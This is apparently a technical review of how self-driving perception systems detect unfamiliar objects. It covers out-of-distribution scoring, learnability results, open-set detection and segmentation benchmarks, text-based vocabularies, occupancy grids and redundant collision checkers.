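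The resemblance between unknown and known classes had a much larger effect than the number of unknown classes. Unknown ImageNet classes close to the known ones lowered the AUROC by 5 to 6 points compared with more distant ones, whereas raising the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6. If this pattern holds on roads, a few unknown objects that look like pedestrians or cars would pose a greater risk than a great many that look like nothing on the system's list. Even the improved classifier reached an AUROC of only 72.8 on the harder ImageNet classes.

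In 2025, Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on the ImageNet classes. Scores that use softmax or logits had an average false-positive rate of over 60% at 95% recall, so they accepted most of the unknown images. Li and colleagues also note that the plain softmax threshold remains competitive with newer methods. New scores such as *TriScore* were still appearing in October 2026, but they start from the same classifier outputs.

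### Novelty or missing familiarity?

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) offers an explanation for why the largest logit works well for detecting unknown objects. A network learns detectors for features that help distinguish its known classes, such as wheels or fur. An unknown object activates fewer of these detectors, so its logits are lower. On this account, the score responds to the absence of familiar features, and the network may be unable to represent what is new about the object.

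One possible sign that an image fits none of a classifier's classes is that it activates fewer features. In a network that had learned six CIFAR-10 classes, an image of a known class activated about ten features above a chosen level, while an image of an unknown class activated about six.

In a second experiment, Dietterich and Guyer traced the effect to the objects themselves. They used photographs with outlined objects, blurred the area inside each outline and recorded which features changed. This identified features that depended on the object and not on the background. In 857 images of unknown classes, features that normally respond to a known object and raise its logit accounted for almost all the variation in the scores. The blurring left each object's outline intact, so the test could have missed features that respond only to shape.

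The familiarity hypothesis also predicts that hiding part of a known object will make it look unknown. Blurring the known objects did reduce the AUROC, from 0.67 to 0.54, which is little better than guessing. A vehicle's classifier could therefore give a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car the same low score as a kangaroo.

The opposite error occurs when a familiar object appears in the same image as an unfamiliar one. A police horse and its rider might fall in the same box, and the rider's features could raise the "pedestrian" logit so much that the classifier fails to flag the horse as unfamiliar. Dietterich and Guyer suggest detecting objects first and scoring each one separately. That works only if the detector has not learned to treat the unfamiliar object as background.

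The hypothesis also suggests a remedy. A developer could train the classifier on extra classes, such as boars, sofas and shopping carts, even if the planner never uses those labels. In another test, Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten known classes and another on the same ten plus 80 others. The extra classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though they were ignored when calculating the score. They gave the network more specialised features, which unknown objects were less likely to activate by accident.

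### What training data cannot settle

A more basic problem, which better features do not solve, is that the training data contain no examples of what the classifier must reject. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied whether any algorithm can overcome this in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection learnable if an algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error possible for its type of classifier as the training set grows. The same algorithm must achieve this for every combination of known and unknown objects under consideration.

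"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that no algorithm can learn to detect unknown classes reliably from examples of known classes alone if the possible combinations of known and unknown data are unrestricted. One obstacle is overlap. Suppose a grainy image could show either a distant pedestrian, which is a known class, or a kangaroo, which is not. Whether the classifier should accept or reject the image depends on how common kangaroos are, and it can't learn that from more pictures of pedestrians.

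The difficulty remains even if no image could belong to both groups. Any finite set of pedestrian pictures is compatible with many different boundaries around the class. An unusual figure just beyond the examples could be a pedestrian under one boundary and an unknown object under another. The training pictures are identical in both cases, so an algorithm must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. Fang and colleagues proved that, for a standard type of neural network, detection in this setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that meeting it offers little practical help.

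Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that detection can be learned under reasonable assumptions. They agree that a lack of overlap between known and unknown objects is not enough, and they extend that negative result to a weaker definition of learning. But if every unknown object is more than some fixed distance τ from every object in the known classes, the software can safely accept anything within τ of a training example and reject everything else. With enough examples, the accepted region covers nearly all the known objects that the system will encounter. Detection is also learnable if the known and unknown groups do not overlap and the probability density of either group varies smoothly enough.

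These results fit the experiments fairly well. Fang and colleagues also found that detection is learnable when unknown images clearly differ from known ones in content and style, and Vaze and colleagues had more success with dissimilar classes. The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible unknown, but a method may still work on the objects that turn up on roads. A developer who relies on such a method assumes a gap between known and unknown objects, and has to show that the gap exists in the features the network uses. There may be no such gap between a fox and a dog, or between a person in a costume and a large animal.

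### Are the methods answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues object that neither a softmax score nor a distance score directly measures whether an object belongs to a new class. A softmax score measures uncertainty about which known label is correct, and a distance score measures whether the object's features are unusual.

Uncertainty about which class fits and uncertainty about whether any class fits do not always occur together. A photograph containing several known objects has more than one correct label, so the classifier is uncertain even though nothing in the picture is new. When Li and colleagues used softmax and logit scores to distinguish such photographs from images of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belonged to no known class, as they were about known objects.

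Distance-based detection fails when training doesn't require the network to learn the features that distinguish a new object from the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The features that separate cats from trucks also separate dogs from trucks, so the network placed the dogs among the cats, and the Mahalanobis method scored an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. A distance limit bounds the "cat" region in feature space, but very different images can still fall inside it.

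One way to test whether the features contain enough information to tell known images from unknown ones is to train a linear classifier directly on the features of both. No real system could be trained this way, because it would need examples of the unknowns in advance. Even with this advantage, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups on difficult datasets, and some error remained with the largest network tested, which had learned from internet-scale data. According to this analysis, no choice of score can recover a distinction that the features do not contain.

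Li and colleagues argue that some popular fixes work no better. One is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. But disagreement reflects a shortage of training data, so it shrinks as the developer collects more pictures of known classes, even though a kangaroo still fits none of them. Another is to model how probable each image is. But an image can be improbable under the known classes without another class explaining it better, and a modern image-generating network failed badly when Li and colleagues used it this way.

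Part of this objection matters less for driving than for benchmarks. If the software cannot distinguish whether an object is a cyclist or a pedestrian, caution is reasonable even though both classes are known. Flagging that object counts as a mistake in an open-set test but may be sensible on the road. Confident errors are the serious ones. If the network classifies a dog as a cat with high confidence, no threshold on the same score will catch the error without also rejecting many real cats.

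An indirect measure can also be useful if it is related to the right one. In Dietterich and Guyer's tests on CIFAR-10, the largest logit reached an AUROC of 0.883, far better than guessing. Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally helps, which agrees with the gain from the 80 extra classes. But some of the benefit in published results may come from training on categories that the test counts as unknown. Vaze and colleagues point out that this happened with one of their ImageNet networks, which did better than its accuracy predicted.

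## How well do perception systems find unknown objects on the road?

Most of the rejection methods described so far start with a picture of one object. A vehicle's sensors capture a whole scene, so the software must detect an object before it can determine that no class fits. If there is a sofa in the road, the software can fail by giving it a known label or by not reporting it at all. Ordinary training makes missing the sofa more likely, because a detector learns to treat unlabelled objects as background.

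A detector gives low confidence scores both to background, such as empty road, and to objects outside its classes. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) calculated how far one group's scores in a standard detector would have to shift, on average, to match another's. On a confidence scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was 0.530 between known objects and background but only 0.126 between unknown objects and background. A developer who lowers the confidence threshold to detect more unknown objects will therefore also admit many patches of background.

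### Open-set object detection

In open-set object detection, a system has to box every object, label the known ones and mark the rest as unknown. Zhang and colleagues suspected that a detector trained on many classes has already learned something about what objects in general look like. Their method, NAN-SPOT, looks for this in the vector of numbers z that the detector computes for each candidate box. It summarises the vector with a quantity called the negative-aware norm:

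NAN(z) = (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_d|) / (number of positive entries in z)

The vectors (6, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both add up to 8, but the first has a norm of 4 and the second has a norm of 2. A high norm means that a few features respond strongly. Other researchers had devised the norm to separate known images from unknown ones. In a detector, it worked better as a sign that an object of some kind was present, and the gap between unknown objects and background widened to 0.195. However, the norm was also high for small fragments and for boxes along the edge of the image.

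Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small model to combine the norm with the ordinary confidence score, the size of the box and its distance from the edge of the image. The model estimates objectness, the chance that a box contains any object. It widened the gap to 0.538. The software keeps the known label on a box with high confidence, labels a box with low confidence but high objectness "unknown", and treats everything else as background.

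COCO-Open, a collection of everyday photographs relabelled to test the method, has 890 images with 4,943 objects from 80 known classes. Every other foreground object counts as unknown, for a total of 1,853. The older version had labels for only 433 unknown objects. PROB, an earlier method, found 46.9% of the unknown objects under the old labels and 37.6% under the new ones, so the missing labels had probably made the task look easier than it was.

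NAN-SPOT found 39.2% of the unknown objects in COCO-Open, the best result of the five methods tested, and its mAP on the known classes was 49.3. The 39.2% is an average over several standards of how tightly a box must fit, so it counts some badly placed boxes as misses. The norm itself contributed little, since the method still found 37.4% without it. NAN-SPOT was much better at not mislabelling unknown objects. It gave them a known label 308 times, compared with 4,131 times for CAT, an earlier detector with a slightly higher mAP. (The count can exceed the number of objects because several boxes can land on one object.)

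Zhang and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate. They evaluated the 100 boxes with the highest objectness in each image, although the average image has fewer than eight labelled objects. A detector could therefore report dozens of objects that do not exist without lowering the share of real objects it finds.

The small model also learned from about 400 images in which annotators had labelled unknown objects as well as known ones, so the test partly measures how well the model generalises from some unknown objects to others. Training took minutes, while the earlier methods needed at least 140 hours of computing on a more powerful processor. The evidence from roads is a few example pictures in which NAN-SPOT marked traffic barriers as unknown.

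### Unknown pixels in camera images

Segmentation software labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) surveys methods that also give each pixel an anomaly score, which produces a map of the regions that fit no class. The map shows an obstacle's shape, which helps a vehicle steer around it. However, many of these methods mark part of an object as unknown and the rest as a known class.

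For example, a method called RbA, short for "rejected by all", adds up the network's support for all the known classes at each pixel and marks the pixel as unknown if the total is low. A pixel with moderate support for both "truck" and "bus" therefore remains known. The software then discards small specks and groups neighbouring unknown pixels into objects. During training, developers paste objects from other photographs into road scenes so that the network learns to give them little support.

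Real unknown objects are rare, so the test sets tend to be small or artificial. Zhao and colleagues list LostAndFound, with 37 kinds of obstacle in 2,104 images, and RoadObstacle21, with 327 test images of obstacles on the road. The 1,000 test images in Fishyscapes Static are street scenes with animals and household items pasted in.

WayPOP, the set of altered Waymo scenes mentioned earlier, is a more elaborate artificial test. Mohan and colleagues inserted 3D models of objects such as guitars, trampolines and alligators, matched the lighting and hid any part of an object that would be behind something else. These objects count as unknown, and 22 ordinary classes count as known. The main test set has 439 inserted objects, which appear 22,766 times in 9,015 images. The score is panoptic quality (PQ), which runs from 0 to 100% and counts an object as found if the predicted and true outlines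 overlap enough:

PQ = average overlap of found objects × found / (found + ½ missed + ½ false alarms)

The best method on unknown objects, PoDS, scored 34.6 on them and 45.1 on the known classes. For unknown objects, its average overlap was 79.8% and the second factor was 43.4%. Mohan and colleagues do not give a separate false-alarm rate, but if false alarms were as common as misses, PoDS found about 43 of every 100 unknown objects and raised about 57 false alarms.

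They also tested whether the methods were detecting the objects or traces of the editing. In a development version of the benchmark, they compared crudely inserted objects with ones that blended into the scene. Better blending lowered RbA's score on unknown objects from 38.0 to 29.9 and Mask2Anomaly's from 38.4 to 24.3, while scores on known classes barely changed. Some of the methods' apparent ability to find unknown objects therefore probably came from detecting these traces, which real debris does not have. For this reason, results from simpler pasted images, such as those in Fishyscapes Static, should be treated with particular caution. The final WayPOP images may still contain such traces, so even the score of 34.6 may be too high.

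Scores also vary between benchmarks. RbA scored 31.9 on unknown objects in WayPOP and 56.5 in PANIC, a set of real street images with 58 kinds of unknown object. The two tests use different known classes and define "unknown" differently, so we can't tell from the gap which is closer to normal driving.

A planner also needs each object to keep the same identity from one moment to the next. WayPOP includes a test of this across five cameras, scored out of 100. The best combination of methods scored 25.5 for unknown objects. Even when Mohan and colleagues gave a leading tracker perfect outlines and labels, it scored only 61.6, although every inserted object was standing still.

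### Unknown points in lidar data

Lidar measures shape and distance directly, which should help with objects that have no name. Mohan, Hindel and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning*, propose a method called ULOPS that divides the space around the car into small cells. For each cell, the network estimates an amount of evidence, e, for each of the K known classes. In the standard form of this technique, the uncertainty is

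u = K / (K + e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K)

If there are three classes and a cell has 27 units of evidence for "car" and none for the others, the uncertainty is 3/30, or 0.1. If the evidence is 14 for "car" and 13 for "truck", the uncertainty is still 0.1, because the object clearly resembles something known. With no evidence for any class, the uncertainty is 1. ULOPS marks cells with unusually high uncertainty as unknown and clusters them into objects.

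The same paper identifies a weakness in the testing of an earlier method, OWL. OWL learned a fixed "other" class from one dataset, and its developers tested it on a second dataset that contained some of the same kinds of object. Its training data therefore already included examples of objects that were supposed to be new. ULOPS also trains on labelled unknown regions, but its developers used different kinds of unknown object for training and testing.

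In *DriveOSS*, a more recent dataset focused on unknown objects, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 driving scenes by day and night, some in rain and snow. They defined 19 known classes. An unknown object is anything else on or immediately beside the drivable surface, such as a cardboard box, an office chair, a ladder or a shopping cart. They placed some of these objects and came across others while driving. Benches, bus shelters and other permanent fixtures away from the road do not affect the score. The test scenes contain 1,156,460 lidar points on unknown objects, or about 308 per frame.

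The best system, LIDO, had an AUROC of 0.917. But to catch 95% of the unknown points, it also had to flag 32.66% of the known ones. (The false-positive rate in the previous section was the reverse, because it counted unknown objects accepted as known.)

The results look much worse once the software has to commit to a threshold. Yan and colleagues measured them with intersection over union (IoU):

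IoU = correct points / (correct points + missed points + false alarms)

LIDO's IoU for unknown objects was 1.07%. Its "unknown" flags also reduced its average IoU for the 19 known classes from 40.99% to 22.98% by overwriting many correct labels.

An IoU of 1.07% means errors outnumbered correctly flagged points by about 92 to 1 (1/0.0107 − 1). Yan and colleagues had chosen a threshold that caught 95% of unknown points in a separate set of scenes. If it caught the same share in the test scenes, LIDO correctly flagged about 290 points in an average frame and wrongly flagged about 27,000. Another network did worse when it used softmax scores. Its IoU for "road" fell from 44.65% to 0.27%, which suggests it flagged almost the whole road surface as unknown.

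A complete vehicle would not need to meet this test's standard. It could avoid a chair after detecting far fewer than 95% of the points on it. Its software could also ignore isolated points or wait for an object to appear in several frames, whereas DriveOSS scores each frame separately. The low IoU therefore shows that the raw anomaly scores need heavy filtering before a planner could use them, not that lidar misses these objects.

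No single anomaly score worked well across the lidar networks. RbA had an AUROC of 0.898 with a network called P3Former but only 0.507, close to chance, with another. Softmax had an AUROC of 0.264 with P3Former, so it usually gave unknown points lower anomaly scores than known ones.

Adding camera images to one of the lidar networks raised its average IoU on known classes in ordinary scenes by 13.46 percentage points, but lowered its AUROC for unknown points with all five scores tested. In photographs, by contrast, Vaze and colleagues found that better classifiers were also better at rejecting unknown classes. Combining sensors did help in WayPOP, where adding lidar to a camera network raised RbA's PQ on unknown objects from 31.9 to 34.1.

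### Replacing the class list with text

An open-vocabulary model looks for whatever categories a developer types in. Many of these models use CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. CLIP converts an image into a vector u and a phrase into a vector v, and training makes the vectors similar when the phrase belongs with the image. It measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them:

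similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The software classifies an object by comparing its image with phrases such as "a car" and "a person", then applying softmax to the similarities. A developer can add a kangaroo category by typing "a kangaroo", without collecting or labelling any pictures.

However, the list is still finite whenever the software uses it. If the phrases are "a car", "a person" and "a kangaroo", softmax divides all the probability among those three, so a sofa gets one of their labels. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) also notes that open-vocabulary methods need a fixed vocabulary when they run, while unknown objects can be anything.

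A developer can instead list the known classes and flag anything that matches all of them poorly. *Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving* (2022) does this for clusters of lidar points that a detector has left unlabelled. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP to compare suspicious regions of a camera image with phrases for 19 known classes, and confirms an anomaly only if the region resembles none of them. This second check can remove false alarms but cannot recover an object that the first stage missed. It could also discard a real obstacle that resembles a known class, such as a mannequin lying in the road.

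Another option is to add a general phrase such as "obstacle", but almost anything can be an obstacle, so the word describes an object's situation more than its appearance. A caption for a photograph of a mattress is more likely to contain "mattress" than "obstacle", so the model has little basis for connecting mattresses with the word "obstacle".

In WayPOP, Mohan and colleagues gave ODISE, an open-vocabulary segmentation model, six sets of phrases for unknown objects to measure how much the wording matters.

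| Phrases for unknown objects | PQ, unknown | PQ, known |
|---|---|---|
| unknown object | 7.7 | 24.1 |
| foreign object | 12.4 | 24.2 |
| unknown object, unseen object, novel object, foreign object | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| object, thing, item, entity | 17.7 | 24.0 |
| road hazard, road debris, fallen object, obstacle | 23.3 | 24.4 |
| Ten phrases, including "debris", "lost cargo" and "obstacle" | 30.9 | 24.1 |

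The best wording scored four times as high as the worst, so phrases like "obstacle" can help. A developer can tune the phrases on a test set, but that set may not represent the objects a vehicle will meet later. The ten-phrase list scored only 23.6 on a second WayPOP set, whose objects include dragons and four-legged robots.

Four other open-vocabulary models scored 1.0 or less on unknown objects with the same ten phrases. Mohan and colleagues attribute much of this to the order in which the models process an image. Models such as FC-CLIP first propose regions, and a classifier trained on a fixed list of categories then removes those it labels "void". Only the remaining regions are compared with the text, so a region containing a sofa may be removed before it can be matched to the word "obstacle". The version of ODISE in the test was trained on captions instead of a fixed list, and it kept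 more of the unfamiliar regions. OpenWorldSAM, which searches the image directly for what a phrase describes, failed because the phrases were too general to guide the search.

With its best phrases, ODISE scored close to PoDS on unknown objects (30.9 against 34.6) but far below it on known classes (24.1 against 45.1). The comparison on known classes is not quite fair, because PoDS had trained on Waymo's images and ODISE had not. PoDS had also trained on pasted examples of unfamiliar objects.

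*Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* proposes Clipomaly, a method that marks and names unknown regions, adding words to its vocabulary as it runs. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on established pixel-level benchmarks without any training on anomalies. A name could help a planner, since a deer, unlike a box, may run. But the expanded vocabulary can still lack the right word, and a wrong name could lead the planner to expect the wrong behaviour.

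### The COOOL contests

A contest on rare hazards used COOOL, the collection of more than 200 dashcam videos. AlShami and colleagues asked entrants to determine when the driver began to react, which objects were hazardous and what they were. The videos contain both ordinary hazards, such as cars, and unusual ones, such as kangaroos, but the contest did not score them separately. The annotations include over 100,000 boxes for vehicles and 40,000 for animals, but the same animal gets a new box in every frame.

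The entrants received the videos with boxes already marking the objects and had to choose which objects were hazards, so the contest did not test whether their software could detect a kangaroo. AlShami and colleagues designed the scoring to penalise entrants who named too many objects as hazards, but it does not produce a separate false-alarm rate.

Picek, Čermák and Hanzl (2024) report in *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving* that the winner scored 0.573 out of 1 and that their own entry came second of 32 with 0.518. The second-place score was the average of three results: 0.821 for detecting the driver's reaction, 0.570 for identifying the hazards and 0.162 for naming them. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because assuming that the driver was reacting from the first frame would have scored 0.688.

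Picek and colleagues identified hazards by running a closed-set classifier on every box and treating anything outside a short list of traffic classes as hazardous. The list included "tank" and "cloud" because the classifier often gave those labels to small or poorly lit vehicles. "Shark" and "seal" were among the classifier's ten most frequent labels. The method worked fairly well because it only had to separate traffic from everything else.

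The names came from a small 2024 vision-language model, which was asked for the five most likely labels. The five most frequent words in its answers became the candidate names, but they usually didn't include the correct one. Current models would probably do better, although many of the objects are tiny and blurred.

The successor contest in 2025, 2COOOL, put more emphasis on description. AlShami and colleagues combined COOOL with two other collections into a set of about 700 clips. Entrants had to estimate the time until a hazard or accident, decide whether either occurred, identify its type, list who was involved and rate the severity of any crash. A language model then turned the answers into a written report for automatic scoring and, for the best entries, human judging. The organisers' outline predates the contest and gives no winning scores. A good report would help a developer search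 old recordings for rare events, but it is weak evidence that a car could detect the hazard in time to brake.

### Do the tests resemble real incidents?

The benchmarks most closely represent lost cargo, such as a box, ladder or chair lying still on the road. The recalls described earlier mostly involved other things.

Missing a chain across a driveway would lower a system's score by almost nothing in a test like DriveOSS that counts lidar points, because the chain returns few of them. Some methods also filter out thin objects. In WayPOP, the software for RbA smooths its map of unknown regions, which erases anything less than three pixels wide, and then drops regions smaller than 200 pixels. This removes specks that would otherwise be false alarms, but it could also remove a distant chain.

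Other incidents involved objects that the benchmarks count as known. Both DriveOSS and WayPOP have a class for poles, so a system that labelled Waymo's utility pole correctly would get full credit, even if it then treated the pole as safe to hit. Similarly, a segmentation network could perfectly outline the towed pickup in Phoenix and the truck towing it, and the software that uses its output could still predict the wrong path for both. Neither benchmark scores predicted paths, and none of WayPOP's inserted objects move.

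Most of these tests don't cover floods because water on a road is not a separate object. DriveOSS includes rainy scenes, but its annotators marked only physical obstacles as unknown. A network that labelled a flooded lane "road" might therefore be scored as correct.

The false-alarm rates are also hard to apply to ordinary driving, because benchmark developers choose images that contain hazards. Each of the 100 test images in RoadAnomaly21 shows a street scene with at least one anomaly, and the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound leaves out images without objects. These tests can measure how many familiar pixels a system flags in a scene with an obstacle, but measuring how often a car would brake unnecessarily would require long recordings of uneventful driving.

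## Can a vehicle avoid an object it cannot name?

A car can avoid a sofa without recognising it. The planner needs input showing that something solid is in the car's path, how fast it is moving and how far away it is. Class-agnostic detection provides this by finding occupied space or moving matter without classifying it. It could therefore help with objects that an ordinary detector misses because it was trained to treat them as background.

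### From sensor returns to occupied space

The simplest way to detect an obstacle without naming it uses lidar. Software estimates the height of the road surface, removes the points that lie on it and groups the remaining points that are close together. It treats each group as an obstacle, whatever its shape.

An occupancy grid organises the evidence by place. It divides the surroundings into small cells and stores the evidence that something fills each one, usually as log-odds. If p is the probability that a cell is occupied,

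evidence = ln[p / (1 − p)]

An unobserved cell starts at p = 0.5, where the evidence is zero. Suppose one laser return from inside the cell would raise p to 0.7, and one beam passing through would lower p to 0.4. Each return then adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to the evidence, and each passing beam subtracts 0.41. After three returns, the evidence is 2.54 and p is 0.93.

This method reacts slowly when an object enters a previously empty space. Ten passing beams leave a cell's evidence at −4.1, and it takes five returns to make it positive. If the lidar scans ten times a second and hits the cell once per scan, that takes half a second, in which a car at 45 mph covers 10 metres. *ERA* (2026), a navigation method for robots, removes the delay by giving a cell positive evidence as soon as a sensor detects an obstacle there. It also caps the evidence so that later views can clear a false obstacle,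 but a single false reading can still block a path briefly.

A grid also has to distinguish free space from space that no sensor has observed. A beam that passes through a cell is evidence that the cell is empty, but there is no such evidence for the space behind a parked van. *ERA* separately records whether a sensor has observed each cell. According to CMU Robotics Institute's *What a Perception System Doesn’t See Can Help It Understand*, self-driving software has typically matched lidar points to known shapes without considering which areas were hidden.

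An object may still be there after software stops detecting it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a defect that could cause a stopped Zoox robotaxi to lose track of a person lying right beside it and start moving again. An occupancy grid that kept the person's cells marked as occupied until a sensor found them empty would guard against this, although it would also make the car wait for people who had left unseen.

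Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, applies a stricter rule, "No Measurement Left Behind", which requires the software to account for every sensor measurement (Aurora, 2021). The software first attributes measurements to recognised objects, fixed scenery, sensor artefacts and known obscurants such as exhaust. It tags whatever remains as generic objects, tracks the ones that move and predicts their paths. In the company's demonstration, a box falls from a pickup, the software tags it as a generic object and the vehicle stops.

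### A mattress in the lane

Suppose a mattress has fallen off a truck and is still sliding forward at 3 metres per second. It is 1.5 metres wide and 0.3 metres thick. A car 60 metres behind it is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The car's lidar has beams 0.1° apart horizontally and 0.2° apart vertically.

At 60 metres, neighbouring beams are about 10 cm apart horizontally and 21 cm apart vertically, so one or two rows of about 14 points land on the back of the mattress. The software removes the points on the road and assigns the others to cells 20 cm across. Each row fills about eight cells side by side. This gives the planner an occupied region 1.5 metres wide and too tall to pass under the car.

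The software estimates the region's motion by comparing scans. If the region has moved forward 1.5 metres in half a second, its speed is 3 metres per second. *AevaScenes* (2026), a dataset recorded with a newer type of lidar called FMCW, describes how these sensors measure each point's speed along the beam in a single sweep, which is faster than comparing scans. Here the sensor would measure the gap closing at 17 metres per second, and subtracting that from the car's speed of 20 gives the mattress's speed. However, someone crossing directly ahead of the car has almost no speed along the beam, so the software would still have to compare scans to measure their sideways movement.

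The planner can then calculate whether to brake. If it allows half a second to confirm the obstacle and can brake at up to 7 m/s²,

distance during the delay = 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres

distance while braking = 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

The car needs 39 metres to stop and has 60, even if the mattress stops immediately. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* describes a rule that requires a vehicle to begin its safety procedure, at the latest, just before the area the procedure would cover meets an obstacle. The car could therefore wait about one more second. If it began immediately, gentler braking at 4.4 m/s² after the half-second delay would stop it 5 metres short of the mattress. It could also change lanes if its sensors had observed that the cells in the next lane were free.

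The software assumed that the returns came from something solid, though it never assigned a class. It also needed enough returns, and at 120 metres the rows of beams would be 42 cm apart and could pass above and below the mattress.

### How well do camera-based grids work?

Ordinary cameras do not measure distance, so a neural network has to estimate which parts of the scene are filled. It divides the space into small cubes called voxels and marks each one as free or occupied.

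Most research networks also give each occupied voxel a class. This brings back the closed-set problem because, as *LOC* (2025) notes, these methods typically train on a fixed set of classes. In SemanticKITTI, a common test, the network labels each voxel as one of 19 classes or "free space". If an unfamiliar object matches none of the 19 well, the network can label its voxels "free space".

*Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested such networks on unknown objects. The researchers used an image generator to add 26 kinds of object, including animals and rubbish bags, to street scenes, and prepared a second test from recordings of real objects. Their method, OccOoD, gives each voxel an anomaly score. Most of the same researchers then developed a stronger method, described in *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026).

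The table shows average precision, which is the share of flagged voxels that are correct, averaged over looser and stricter thresholds. A flagged voxel counts as correct if it falls within the stated distance of an unknown object. A perfect score is 100.

| Method | Generated objects, 1.2 m | Real objects, 1.2 m | Real objects, 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxDet | 14.0 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| SGN | 22.9 | 11.3 | 2.9 |
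| OccOoD | 23.4 | 11.4 | 3.1 |
| ProOOD (added to SGN) | 62.7 | 24.2 | 8.0 |

ProOOD more than doubled the score on real objects, but on average about three in four of its flags were still wrong. A position error of a metre matters little if the car is stopping, but much more if it is steering past the object.

These scores measure whether the software flags an object as unknown, but a car can avoid an object that its software hasn't flagged. In one street scene, the network labelled a box on the road as a motorcycle. It still marked the voxels as occupied, so a planner could still have stopped the car, although it might have predicted that the "motorcycle" would move away. In another scene, SGN marked only a few scattered voxels where an item of clothing lay. This error is more dangerous because a planner could treat the gaps as free space.

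On ordinary SemanticKITTI scenes, the best version of ProOOD achieved a 46.8% overlap (IoU) between predicted and true occupied space when labels were ignored, and an average IoU of 18.1% across the 19 classes. It was therefore much better at finding occupied space than at naming what was there. Both figures are low partly because the test includes hidden regions that the network has to guess.

Detectors that draw boxes can use the same idea. In *UNCOVER*, Schmarje, Sakman and colleagues (2024) trained a detector to estimate how much of each proposed box is filled by real objects of any class. They also used depth measurements to remove false alarms, particularly close to the car.

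Evidence from commercial systems consists mainly of examples. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) describes a burnt trailer that partly blocked a highway lane near El Paso. The software's training data had included nothing like it, but the software treated it as an obstacle and steered around it. Aurora also reports that lidar detected a table on a dark highway long before headlights would have revealed it. These examples show that the method can work, but Aurora gives no rate of missed objects or false alarms.

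### Separate collision checks

Some developers run a second system beside the main one to catch its mistakes. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), Zoox's account of its safety methods as reprinted by CleanTechnica, describes an extra layer that checks the main system's planned path and uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether to intervene. A Zoox job notice, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, adds that the layer processes raw sensor data with geometric algorithms and deep learning. A Zoox patent application, *Perception Collision Avoidance* (King, Kling and colleagues, 2020), had already described a secondary system that avoids a collision when the primary one has a problem.

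NVIDIA's Safety Force Field also works as an independent supervisor. Ng, writing for the company, says it can veto the controls chosen by a human driver or an automated system. NVIDIA has a mathematical proof that collisions cannot occur if all road users follow the rule and both perception and vehicle control stay within their design margins. The second condition is hard to meet for objects the system cannot name. If perception misses a chain, Safety Force Field will not stop the car from driving through it.

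The benefit of a second system depends on how often the two fail together. Suppose each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both systems will miss one in a million. If 5% of the main system's misses have a cause that also defeats the second system, such as dust on shared sensors, both will miss at least one in 20,000. Zoox's two systems have separate software, but the job notice suggests they use the same sensors.

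Aurora's second layer, the Remainder Explainer, is less separate from the main perception software because it analyses only the sensor returns that software could not classify. It should help with a sofa that matches no class, but if the main software wrongly attributed the sofa's returns to exhaust, the second layer would have nothing to analyse. Waymo (2021) describes another form of redundancy, in which software combines camera, lidar and radar data to make detections more reliable. This helps when one sensor performs badly, but it still produces a single interpretation that can be wrong.

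Zoox does not state in its summary how often its checker intervenes or how many of those interventions are unnecessary. The Next Web (2026) notes that Zoox also does not disclose its fleet's overall safety figure.

### Where geometry is not enough

Lidar can detect things that are not solid. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that rain, fog and snow scatter laser pulses and create false points. Exhaust can do the same, and Aurora warned in 2021 that a vehicle might stop suddenly if its software mistook an exhaust cloud for an obstacle. Radar helps because it passes through fog and rain. Lidar points with no matching radar return may therefore come from vapour, but they may also come from a cardboard box or a foam mattress, which reflect radar weakly.

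Ignoring clouds of smoke is dangerous too. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard and tried to steer away before stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles whose software might not detect or respond to such smoke. A car can drive through smoke, but it should slow down because the smoke may hide people and equipment. An occupancy grid would need a way to record poor visibility as well as free and occupied space.

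Some solid objects, such as plastic bags, are harmless to hit, so Aurora's software gives each unclassified object a learned "avoidance score", based partly on its size, movement and estimated material. Aurora's examples include a cinder block, which is dangerous to hit, and a tumbleweed, which a truck can run over if it cannot change lanes. The score avoids needless emergency braking, but it again depends on an estimate of what kind of thing the object is, and that estimate can be wrong, as Waymo's probably was for the utility pole.

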